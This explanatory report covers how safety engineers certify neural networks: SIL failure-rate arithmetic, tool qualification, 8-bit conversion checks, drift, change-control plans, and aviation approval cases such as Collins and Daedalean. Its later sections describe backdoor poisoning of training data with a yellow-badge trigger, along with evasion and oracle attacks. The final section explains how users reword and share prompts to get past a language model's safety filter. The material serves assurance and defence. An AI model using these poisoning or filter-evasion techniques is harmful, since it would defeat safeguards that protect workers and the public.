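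A SIL concerns how often a safety function fails, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Suppose the network misses 1% of operators with dark skin but 0.1% of others. An average miss rate can hide this bias, and the Act's data rules require the manufacturer to look for it. But a network that misses 5% of operators in every group could pass a check for bias, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy rather than setting an integrity level that would exclude such a network.

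Some requirements conflict. The camera's recordings would help investigators after an accident, but they would also show what every worker did all day. The manufacturer could store only the network's scores, which would protect privacy but wouldn't show whether glare or a dark coat caused a miss.

Human oversight is another example. Under the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system should, as appropriate, be able to override its output. Under machinery law, a guard must not be easy to bypass. An operator should be able to stop the arm even when the camera detects nobody, but a button that restarts it while the camera detects a person would defeat the guard. The delegated act should distinguish these two kinds of override.

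The most important piece of evidence is missing from both columns, because neither explains how to compare the network's miss rate with the SIL. Suppose an operator enters the cell three times in 24 hours, and the network misses 0.2% of entries from start to finish. If the assessor counts every such miss as a dangerous failure, the rate is

(3 / 24) × 0.002 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or 250 times the SIL 2 limit. If the assessor counts only broken hardware and software faults, the same guard might pass. The manufacturer could complete every document that both sets of rules require without settling which of these calculations is right.

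## What can undo the evidence after training: tools, updates or attacks?

Even after an assessor has decided how to count the camera guard's misses and accepted the test results, those results apply only to one set of weights, running in one program on one computer and given images like those in the test. They may no longer apply if a converter rounds the weights, if the team retrains the network, or if a worker deliberately wears a jacket that the camera doesn't recognise to avoid stopping the arm.

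### Which tools have to be qualified?

Engineers use dozens of programs to build a safety function, and an error in one of them can end up in the product. Tool qualification means showing that a tool works well enough for the team to rely on its output. IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes by the harm a faulty one could do:

| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Example from the camera guard |
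|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that reaches the executable code | The editor for the requirements |
| T2 | Hide an error, but not create one | The program that counts misses on the test set |
| T3 | Put an error into the product | The converter, the compiler and the training framework |

For T2 and T3 tools, the team has to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool might fail. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that the tool works as documented, either from a record of successful use or from tests.

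Under ISO 26262, the team first determines whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, the team estimates how likely it is to catch that error. A high chance gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Lower chances give levels 2 and 3, which require the tool to be qualified. A converter that might corrupt a weight is at level 3 if nobody checks the result, but at level 1 if the team thoroughly compares the original and converted networks after every conversion.

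In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A code generator whose output nobody checks needs TQL-1 for DAL A software and TQL-3 for DAL C. A tool that can only fail to detect errors usually needs TQL-5.

### Why not qualify PyTorch?

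PyTorch is a widely used library for training neural networks. It is very large, new versions appear every few months, and it relies on graphics-chip libraries whose source code the user can't inspect. According to its documentation, results may differ between versions and between machines. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider reverse-engineering a training framework and rebuilding it exactly. They call this highly costly, and the work would apply to only one version.

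Qualification would also prove less than it does for a compiler. A correct compiler turns correct source code into a correct program, but a flawless training framework can still produce a network that misses kneeling operators, and one that computes some slopes slightly wrong may produce a good network. The common approach is therefore to verify the trained network and control what happens to it afterwards. EASA, which follows this approach, asks applicants to identify the training environment, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues they have to qualify it only if they claim credit for it.

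This works only if the test doesn't share the framework's faults. Suppose an image-loading routine cuts off the bottom tenth of every image, where kneeling people appear. If the team uses the routine for both training and testing, the network is never tested on those people, and its score looks fine. The team should therefore worry more about the small T2 program that counts misses than about the training framework, and should ideally write that program separately.

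In September 2026, EASA took a similar position on AI-based tools in aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Checking a tool's output fully can be impractical. Reviewers can check every line of a 300-line program written by a language model, but if a network labels a million training pictures, people will check only a sample. Finding no mistakes in 3,000 random labels shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, so almost 1,000 of the million could still be wrong. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-related systems. The appendix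 may help settle how much checking is enough.

### Converting a network from 32 to 8 bits

Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The small computer in a robot cell may calculate faster with 8-bit integers, so engineers convert the weights. They divide each one by a common scale and round the result to a whole number between −127 and 127.

Take a neuron with three weights, 1.27, −0.354 and 0.013. The largest must become 127, so the scale is 0.01 and the integers are 127, −35 and 1. For pixels with brightness 51, 153 and 255 out of 255, the original neuron computes

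1.27 × 0.2 − 0.354 × 0.6 + 0.013 × 1 = 0.0546.

The converted one computes

(127 × 51 − 35 × 153 + 1 × 255) × 0.01 / 255 = 0.0540.

Each rounding error is at most 0.005, but a neuron that takes in 2,048 pixels adds up 2,048 of them. In the worst case they total about 10, which would make the output meaningless. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1 even for an all-white picture. The team has to measure the effect, because the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful and the typical total is not a guaranteed limit.

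The program must also store the running sum in a large enough integer. One white pixel times the largest weight is 32,385, and a signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767. Adding a second such product would overflow it, and on many processors the sum would then turn negative.

### Checking that the two networks are equivalent

EASA wants the conversion requirements to specify the tolerance for this comparison. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, show how to derive such a tolerance.

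Suppose the trained camera network misses 20 of 10,000 people and the requirement allows 30 misses. If only ten of the people it detects score between the threshold of 0.50 and 0.53, a conversion that changes every score by at most 0.03 can add no more than ten misses. The team therefore sets the tolerance at 0.03 and runs the original and converted networks on the same pictures to check that no score changes by more than that.

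This comparison only checks whether the networks agree, so the team can use ordinary recordings from the cell without labeling them. If the scores stay within the tolerance on 300,000 independent frames, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one frame in 100,000 exceeds it. Valot and colleagues doubt that the test set alone is enough for this, although EASA's objective for evaluating the converted model refers only to that set. They leave a proof covering all inputs to future work.

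They tried the method on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates loads. The table gives the largest difference between the trained network and each converted version:

| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
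| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 12-bit and 10-bit versions failed for both networks. Valot and colleagues also count the 14-bit load estimator as a failure, although the difference they print is below the limit, perhaps because they truncated it. They didn't test 8 bits, which would very probably also fail. A network that only has to decide whether someone is present may tolerate 8 bits better, because small changes in its output matter only near the threshold.

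However, the limit of 0.008 is too generous. It is derived from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the network explains, using a formula that includes the network's average signed error, 0.017. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, but rounding might push each estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. A safe formula has to use the average size of the errors, 0.053, which lowers the limit to about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version then becomes a borderline case, while the version on the embedded processor still passes by a factor of several thousand.

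### A precise format for the model

The engineers who program the guard need an exact description of the network. They often get it in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that lists the network's operations and weights independently of the training framework. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX sometimes leaves out critical details of an operation and doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

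Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A description that doesn't specify the order therefore allows several answers. Specifying everything down to the processor's registers would make the results identical bit for bit, but earlier work found this burdensome, so accepting results within a tolerance is attractive.

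*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) argues that black-box deployment software is acceptable for mainstream products but a blocking point for highly safety-critical ones. Such software may, for example, round some of a model's weights on the fly to suit an accelerator chip. A working group called SONNX is therefore writing a safety-related profile of the ONNX format with precise rules for each operation. According to *SONNX*, a 2026 DATE conference abstract, the group has initial results and wants to avoid diverging from ordinary ONNX.

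Code generators then turn the description into C, which avionics engineers already know how to review and test. Valot and colleagues used two open-source generators, ACETONE and onnx2c, for the load estimator. Neither supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and generated the code from there. They also had to adjust the exported ONNX files to suit the generators. Each manual step can introduce a mistake, which the comparison with the trained network should catch.

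This route works less well for large networks that need graphics chips. EASA says existing hardware guidance doesn't account for how these chips share resources and schedule work, and it expects they will need specific guidance.

### Why most guidance wants frozen models

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stops training before release, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI. EASA and the first issue of ED-324 have the same restriction.

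If a system keeps learning in use, an assessor has no fixed version to test. Ten guards in ten factories would gradually become ten different networks, and after an accident investigators might be unable to reconstruct the one that failed. The system can also learn the wrong behavior. For example, if a guard learns from an operator who presses "false alarm" whenever it stops the arm, sometimes while a colleague is inside, it learns to ignore people.

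A frozen network has a different problem, which is that the factory around it changes. Suppose it misses 0.2% of people in the old uniforms and 2% of people in a new dark one. When a third of the staff have switched, the average miss rate is

2/3 × 0.2% + 1/3 × 2% = 0.8%,

four times the original rate, although no weight has changed. Engineers call this drift. EASA asks applicants to record data in operation and to set thresholds that show whether the design assumptions still hold. For the guard, a simple measurement such as the brightness of people's clothing could reveal the new uniform before anyone is hurt, without waiting for misses that nobody may notice. The factory could then issue reflective vests, which would cost much less than retraining the network and assessing it again.

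### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get planned changes, such as retraining a model, approved in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to do this in 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update follows the approved plan, the maker can release it without a new submission.

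Take the program that moves brain scans with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan might look like this:

- The developer may retrain the network once a year to include new models of scanner, without changing its purpose or design.
- Each version must find at least 94% of bleeds in a sealed test set, and at least 92% for every scanner model.
- If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one.
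- Detecting tumours as well would be a new purpose, so it would need a new submission.

Under the plan, the developer should compare every version with a fixed limit. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 90% without breaking the rule. The developer also needs new test scans from time to time, since reusing old ones makes the results look too good.

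Such plans suit medical devices partly because a few hundred scans can test the limit. For a SIL 2 guard, testing a limit on the failure rate would take about 3 million failure-free hours per update if no other evidence counted. Agreeing on the procedure with an assessor in advance wouldn't shorten the test.

### How much evidence still applies after retraining?

It depends on what the evidence is about. The table shows what a team could reasonably keep after two common changes to the camera guard:

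| Evidence | Same weights, new processor | New weights, same processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and SIL | Keep | Keep, if the guard's task and surroundings are the same |
| Checks of the training data | Keep | Keep for old pictures, check the new ones |
| Review of the program code | Keep for unchanged code | Keep, if only the weights file changed |
| Miss rate on the test set | Keep, if the outputs agree within the tolerance | Measure again |
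| Response time | Measure again | Check again |
| Failure-free hours in use | Keep only with a strong comparison | Start again, or justify partial credit |

Any change of platform requires an impact analysis, and an earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report of EASA's approach.

A team can justify partial credit by comparing the old and new networks. The new one can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree. Suppose testing has shown that the old network misjudges fewer than 1 in 1,000 clips of a person or trolley entering the cell. The team runs 100,000 stored clips through both networks and finds 50 disagreements. Reviewers watch only those 50 clips and decide that the old network was right in five of them. At 95% confidence, the new network adds errors in at most about 1 clip in 10,000, so its total error rate is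 below roughly 1.1 in 1,000.

The method is less useful at the low failure rates a SIL requires. With three entries in 24 hours, one extra miss in 100,000 entries adds 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is over the SIL 2 limit. The clips must also include the conditions that prompted the retraining, such as the new uniform.

### Why an attacker breaks the failure rate

A failure rate is meaningful only if nobody chooses the network's inputs. If a network fails on one picture in a million, an attacker with a copy of the network can search for such a picture and show it to the camera every time. The probability of failure under that attack is close to 1, even though every test result was correct.

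The attacker may be one of the people the guard protects. Workers sometimes defeat guards that slow them down, and an operator who notices that the arm keeps moving when he wears a certain jacket can do so without knowing anything about neural networks.

EASA's concept paper asks applicants to consider three kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker uses an adversarial example, a slightly altered input, to cause a wrong output. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the network carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare another attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data to make the network behave as they want.

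Adding a second network may not stop evasion, because an input that fools one network often fools another trained on similar data. A pressure-sensitive floor is a better second channel because it detects a person's weight, which an altered image doesn't affect.

Testing can fail to detect data poisoning. Suppose somebody adds pictures of people wearing a particular yellow badge to the training data and labels them "no person". The network may learn to ignore anyone wearing that badge but otherwise work normally. If nobody in the test set wears one, the miss rate looks unchanged, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Random labelling mistakes don't have such a specific effect.

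Teams can protect the data by restricting who may change them, recording every change and comparing labels from separate sources. EASA also mentions STRIP, which blends an input picture with others. If the network's answer hardly changes, a hidden trigger may be controlling it.

Pre-trained networks and model files need protection too. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, as described by iTeh Standards, covers tampering with pre-trained components as well as training data, and gives criteria for deciding whether a countermeasure is adequate. The ONNX project treats a malicious model file as a threat in its security documentation, and notes that loading a file doesn't automatically check that the model follows the specification, so the user has to run that check separately.

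None of this produces a failure rate. EASA says that no commonly recognised protection works in all cases and that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely under an unforeseen attack.

### How the standards connect safety and security

Safety engineers have traditionally left attackers to security engineers. But according to IEC, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires teams to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, in every relevant phase of the lifecycle. If they find a reasonably foreseeable threat, they must protect the safety function against it. For security requirements, the draft refers readers to the IEC 62443 series.

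It also refers to IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report on coordinating safety and security. Its guiding principles are that security measures should protect safety functions, that safety measures shouldn't weaken security, and that the two should work together without conflict. For example, a password on the guard's settings protects the safety function, but a password prompt on the emergency stop button would defeat the button's purpose.

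In cars, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. Teams describe what an attack could lead to, then rate the harm and the attack's feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. A team might find that tampering with the pedestrian detector's updates would cause severe harm but be difficult, while placing a misleading picture at the roadside would be easier but affect only the cars that pass it. These ratings replace the failure rate, but they can change suddenly if someone publishes a tool that makes an attack easy. ISO 26262 requires safety and cybersecurity teams to exchange information, so a new attack should lead to a review of the safety argument.

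The first issue of ED-324 does not cover information security, according to the committee's slides from SAE International & EUROCAE. The committee approved an information security subgroup in July 2025, and EUROCAE listed the subgroup's assessment as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. Until then, aircraft makers have the existing airworthiness rules on information security and EASA's objectives, which are to identify AI-specific threats, document countermeasures and verify that these work.

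### When a security patch invalidates the safety evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the library that runs the camera guard's neural network. An attacker on the factory's computer network could use the flaw to take over the controller. The supplier releases a patch the next day. The security team wants to install it immediately, but the safety team has evidence only for the old version, and repeating all the tests would take six weeks.

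The engineers can start with the comparison they used for the conversion. They run both versions of the library on 300,000 recorded frames and get identical scores, so the evidence for the miss rate still applies, to a good approximation. But the patch adds checks that increase the processing time for each frame from 80 to 140 milliseconds. The arm now stops 0.52 seconds after a person enters, up from 0.46. That exceeds the required 0.5 seconds, so a person walking in could reach the arm before it stops.

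The patched guard is too slow, and the old one is open to attack. The factory can disconnect the controller from the network while engineers look for a solution, or slow the arm down so that it stops sooner. If neither is possible, it should stop the cell. A manufacturer can make this choice easier by leaving some margin in the stopping time for future patches and by automating the comparison, so that repeating it takes hours instead of weeks.

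## Has a neural network been certified for a safety-related function?

Aircraft equipment makers have sought certification for neural networks. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, at DAL D, the lowest level with any software objectives. Daedalean applied for approval of a network that looks for other aircraft, at DAL C. Searches found no announcement that the authorities have since approved equipment with a learned component.

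### What does a certificate cover?

If the maker of the camera guard advertises "certified AI", the certificate could cover any of four things:

| What the assessor accepted | Example | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A development process | The maker's procedures for specifying, reviewing and testing software | Whether this network works |
| A chip or software platform | A processor suitable for SIL 3 functions | Whether the network running on it detects people |
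| A conventional monitor or second channel | The pressure-sensitive floor, at SIL 2 | Whether the camera adds any protection |
| The learned function | Detection of people in the cell, with a stated miss rate | Whether the factory resembles the test conditions |

Only the last row means that an assessor has accepted a neural network for a safety function.

Collins also has a platform approval, which is separate from its neural network project. In September 2024 it announced the first FAA approval of a display whose processor uses several cores at once, for software at every DAL, according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024). The approval is a Technical Standard Order (TSO) authorization. Aerospace Innovations explains that a TSO sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment, and that an authorization approves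 both the design and its production. A neural network running on this display would still need its own evidence.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates on how a team develops a network rather than on evaluating the network installed in the aircraft.

Announcements can also refer to different stages of an approval. The company first applies, then agrees with the authority on what evidence it must produce. The authority can approve the equipment or its installation only after the company has produced that evidence. A company with an approved issue paper has completed the second stage.

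### Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level

An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most efficient altitude rises during the flight. After two hours it might save fuel by climbing from 35,000 to 37,000 feet, unless the wind is much worse there. Conventional software can calculate the best altitude, but the calculation is demanding for an aircraft computer. Collins trained a compact neural network to do this instead. It suggests an altitude, and the pilot decides whether to climb.

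Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

Collins began by submitting a white paper with three parts:

- The network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD).
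- The training data, how the team collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several TSOs. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network. They don't give the accuracy limits, so outsiders can't judge how strict those limits were.

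The FAA has, however, told industry which characteristics of a trained network it wants applicants to write requirements for. For a cruise-level function, they could look like this:

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | The network agrees with the conventional calculation to within 500 feet |
| Behaviour | It gives no recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the ODD |
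| Expected error | In use, it is off by 200 feet on average |
| Level of confidence | The team is 95% confident in that average |
| Sensitivity | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | The data cover every permitted weight, temperature and wind |

An assessor can check whether the network meets these requirements, however it was developed. The first is easy to test because the conventional calculation supplies the right answer. If that calculation takes one second per case, 100 processors can work through 3 million cases in about eight hours. If the network's answer is within 500 feet of the right one in every case, the team can be 95% confident that it would be further off in fewer than one case in a million, provided the cases resemble real flights.

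At DAL D, Collins also doesn't have to meet DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage, which apply only at DAL C and above. Ford told the panel that the industry doesn't need to reinvent assurance, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they built it. That approach works for the cruise-level function, but at DAL C, good behaviour in tests wouldn't satisfy those objectives.

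Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, conclude that the project showed machine learning can be certified using existing processes. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the FAA and a manufacturer can agree on what to show for a harmless function. They report no approval of equipment that contains the network, and searches found none elsewhere. If the FAA approves the equipment, European operators would also need EASA to accept it. The two authorities have an agreement on recognising each other's findings, which Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend using for AI.

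### Daedalean's landing and traffic systems

Daedalean, a Swiss company, took on the harder problem of certifying networks that interpret camera images, a task for which nobody can write a full specification. To prepare, it carried out two joint projects with EASA. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. In these projects, specialists from the agency and the company worked out methods for developing such a network and assessing its safety.

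The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera system that guides a pilot to the runway. Its main result was the W-shaped development process that EASA later adopted. The project also examined how well networks perform on new data and how to include their errors in a safety assessment.

The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used visual traffic detection, which finds other aircraft in camera images. The team studied the steps the first project had left out, especially moving the trained network to the aircraft's computer without losing the performance measured in development. It also concluded that the system has to recognise when an input is unlike those it was developed for.

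The two projects covered every step of the W, but the report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future approval. EASA was writing its first guidance at the same time, and Cima and colleagues say that the projects and the guidance work helped each other. Daedalean therefore helped to shape objectives that it would later have to meet. This is common in aviation, where few people outside the companies developing a new technology know it well, but it makes a good fit between the objectives and Daedalean's systems weak evidence that the objectives suit other companies' systems.

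The company also tested its landing system in flight with the FAA, which published a report in 2022. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified runways from its training data and others that were not in it. The result is encouraging, but a research programme flies far too few hours to establish a failure rate.

### From application to special condition

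Daedalean says it applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate for its traffic detector. Such a certificate approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft. In April 2022, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a Certification Review Item. In its roadmap, the company planned to have both the traffic detector and the landing guidance certified to DAL C in 2023. It planned an upgrade to DAL B in 2024, so that the system could land the aircraft itself in an emergency.

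EASA has made part of its side of the agreement public. On 19 April 2022 it published a special condition, an extra requirement for projects that the existing rules don't fully cover. It did so because applicants had proposed to build a neural network into their systems, according to EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). EASA doesn't name the applicants, but the date suggests that Daedalean was among them. The condition requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, which was otherwise only guidance. EASA justified this by saying that its rules for small aeroplanes didn't adequately cover explainability or the ethics-based assessment.

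The DAL B plan soon ran into the DAL C ceiling in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper.

Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company locks the network before loading it into the aircraft and sends out improvements as periodic updates. The traffic detector also uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position. Suppose 90% of nearby aircraft broadcast reliably and the network, using only the camera, misses 5% of the rest. The system then misses 0.5% of all aircraft, but still 5% of those that don't broadcast reliably. If it misses a glider without a transmitter, the only backup is for the pilot to see the glider.

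In January 2026 Destinus, which develops interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) promised that work on civil aviation would continue. In ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), the company's chief executive also said that Daedalean would speed up autonomy across its weapons and drones. Searches found no report that the traffic detector has been approved, and it is unclear whether Destinus is still pursuing the application.

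### Did EASA's first approvals arrive?

The expected date for the first approvals has slipped several times. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. According to a CAPA background note, Soudain said a traffic detection system might follow in early 2026.

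Searches found no announcement of any of these approvals. AVweb's September 2026 article on EASA's AI conference describes the agency's discussion of its draft rules and its examination of ten competing AI systems, but mentions no approved learned component. A company would have good commercial reasons to announce the first approval, so the lack of an announcement suggests that there has been none. It isn't proof, because much of the certification process is confidential.

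EASA's July 2026 approval of a runway overrun alerting system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 family looks like a certification of a neural network for a safety-related function. Such systems warn pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI application to be a system of this kind. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), Embraer's system continuously recalculates the landing from the runway's condition and the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability.

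The article doesn't mention machine learning, and the task doesn't require any. An aircraft that touches down at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a).

An aircraft travelling at 70 metres per second needs 980 metres to stop if it slows at 2.5 metres per second squared. On a wet runway where it can slow at only 1.5, it needs about 1,630 metres. If only 1,500 metres remain, conventional code can calculate that the aircraft will overrun and raise the alarm. A manufacturer could use a neural network for part of this, such as estimating how slippery the runway is, but nothing published indicates that Embraer did. The approval therefore doesn't count as the first for a learned component.

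### How high have learned components got?

| System | Level | Status | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise-level advice | DAL D | Means of compliance agreed with the FAA | The pilot decides |
| Daedalean traffic detection | DAL C planned | Application made, no approval found | Pilot's lookout, ADS-B for some aircraft |
| GE runway alignment | DAL A | Research for the FAA | Not an aircraft project |

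The searches found no learned component with an approved high integrity level, and none that carries a high level without a conventional safeguard. Systems have less official acceptance as their functions become more potentially harmful and the right answer becomes harder to establish.

Companies with more ambitious plans also rely on conventional protection. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy system for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Joby engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the panel described by Evans that such modules need surrounding hardware and software to detect a failure, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. These layers can still miss a misclassification made with high confidence, as the monitor in Yang and Wang's driving simulator did.

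All these cases come from aviation, so they don't show whether an assessor has certified a neural network in a machine, a car or a train. A buyer offered a certificate for "person detection, SIL 2" should ask whether the assessor counted people the network fails to detect even when it is fully working.

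## Do functional safety concepts transfer to general-purpose frontier models?

Some functional safety concepts transfer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These are mainly the concepts that organise how people look for hazards and check each other's work, and the failure rates behind the integrity levels mostly don't transfer. Frontier models write programs, answer medical questions and operate other software on request, whereas each network that aircraft makers have put forward for approval does one job, such as recommending a cruising altitude.

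### Five assumptions

Functional safety standards assume that a system has a defined function and a bounded context, that engineers can identify its hazards, that it has a safe state, and that safeguards can work independently of it. The table shows whether these assumptions hold for a general-purpose language model and for the same model in the robot cell. In the cell, operators say what they need, and the model picks one of 12 stored programs. A conventional controller accepts only the codes for those 12 programs and won't start any of them while the pressure-sensitive floor detects a person.

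| Assumption | General-purpose model | Same model in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function | Responds to almost any request | Outputs one of 12 codes |
| Bounded context | Anyone, in any language, with any connected software | One cell and its trained operators |
| Identifiable hazards | From wrong medical advice to cyberattacks | The wrong program starts |
| Safe state | Only for some uses | Arm stopped, brakes on |
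| Independent safeguards | Monitors are often AI models too | Floor and contactors, which don't process language |

In the cell, the model satisfies all five because everything around it limits what it can do. If it mishears an order, the arm does the wrong job in an empty cell. The floor and contactors carry the integrity level, so the model doesn't need one. If the model also had to recognise a shout of "stop" and cut the power, it would become part of a safety function. Its developers would then have to show how often it misses a shout, just as the camera guard's developers have to show how often it misses a person.

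Common definitions of assurance apply to a system in a particular context. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance only for a system "operating within its defined scope", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. The developer of a general-purpose model leaves most of the context for users to determine.

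The safe state also depends on the use. Refusing to answer is safe when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but it may not be when someone describes chest pain. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can stop partway through a task, but stopping doesn't retrieve a file it has already sent.

### Should assessors examine the model or its uses?

One remedy is to assess the risk of each intended use separately, as Khlaaf (2023) recommends in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She calls the risk of general-purpose models "intractable" without a defined context of use, or operational design domain (ODD), because they have so many applications. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle.

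Khlaaf's ODD covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and assets. One example hazard, which she rates "critical" and "probable", is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancer on non-white skin because of gaps in the training data. Her lists contain 17 application areas, eight main groups of people and seven kinds of asset, or 952 combinations. Choosing one application area leaves 56, few enough for a team to discuss individually.

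She also objects to equating alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values, with safety. In safety engineering, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. For example, an aligned program could follow instructions to save energy by running a reactor closer to its temperature limit. Alignment is therefore a requirement on the system, and the team still needs a hazard analysis.

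*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It leaves out companies that build products on those systems, so the safety argument is about the model itself, which is where Khlaaf expects assessment to fail. But if a model can break into computers, every product built on it may have that ability, and the maker of a homework app is badly placed to assess it. The model's developer can focus the argument on one outcome, such as a cyberattack, without listing every use. For ordinary accidents, such as a pharmacy's chatbot recommending the wrong dose, Khlaaf's approach is better.

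Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology defends borrowing from system safety, the tradition of Nancy Leveson. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her lessons to AI: reliable components aren't enough for safety, probabilistic methods don't guarantee it, and operator error results from the operator's environment. Engineers should therefore look for hazards in the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same tradition.

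Khlaaf and Dobbe both want AI developers to adopt hazard analysis, but neither would accept a measured failure rate as proof of safety. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, because software failures are systematic.

### A filter that misses 2 in 100 dangerous requests

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its model, and the filter misses 2 in 100 dangerous requests in tests. The filter's probability of failure on demand is then 0.02, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

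That number would mean something for a plant's emergency shutdown, because an overheating reactor doesn't look for a way around it. A user can reword a blocked request. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

A filter that missed only 2 in 10,000 would reduce this to 1%, but a script that made 5,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The filter may never miss requests on some topics, however the user words them. On others, an attacker may learn from each refusal, and once somebody posts a wording that works, the next user needs only one attempt. The figure of 0.02 therefore applies only to the test set, and in real use the probability of failure can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on who is asking and for what.

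The filter's 2% miss rate is also in the wrong unit, because IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent use. If 1,000 dangerous requests arrive every day, the filter misses 20 a day, or about 0.8 an hour. Even if only one missed request in 1,000 leads to harm, the rate of harmful failures is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 80 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

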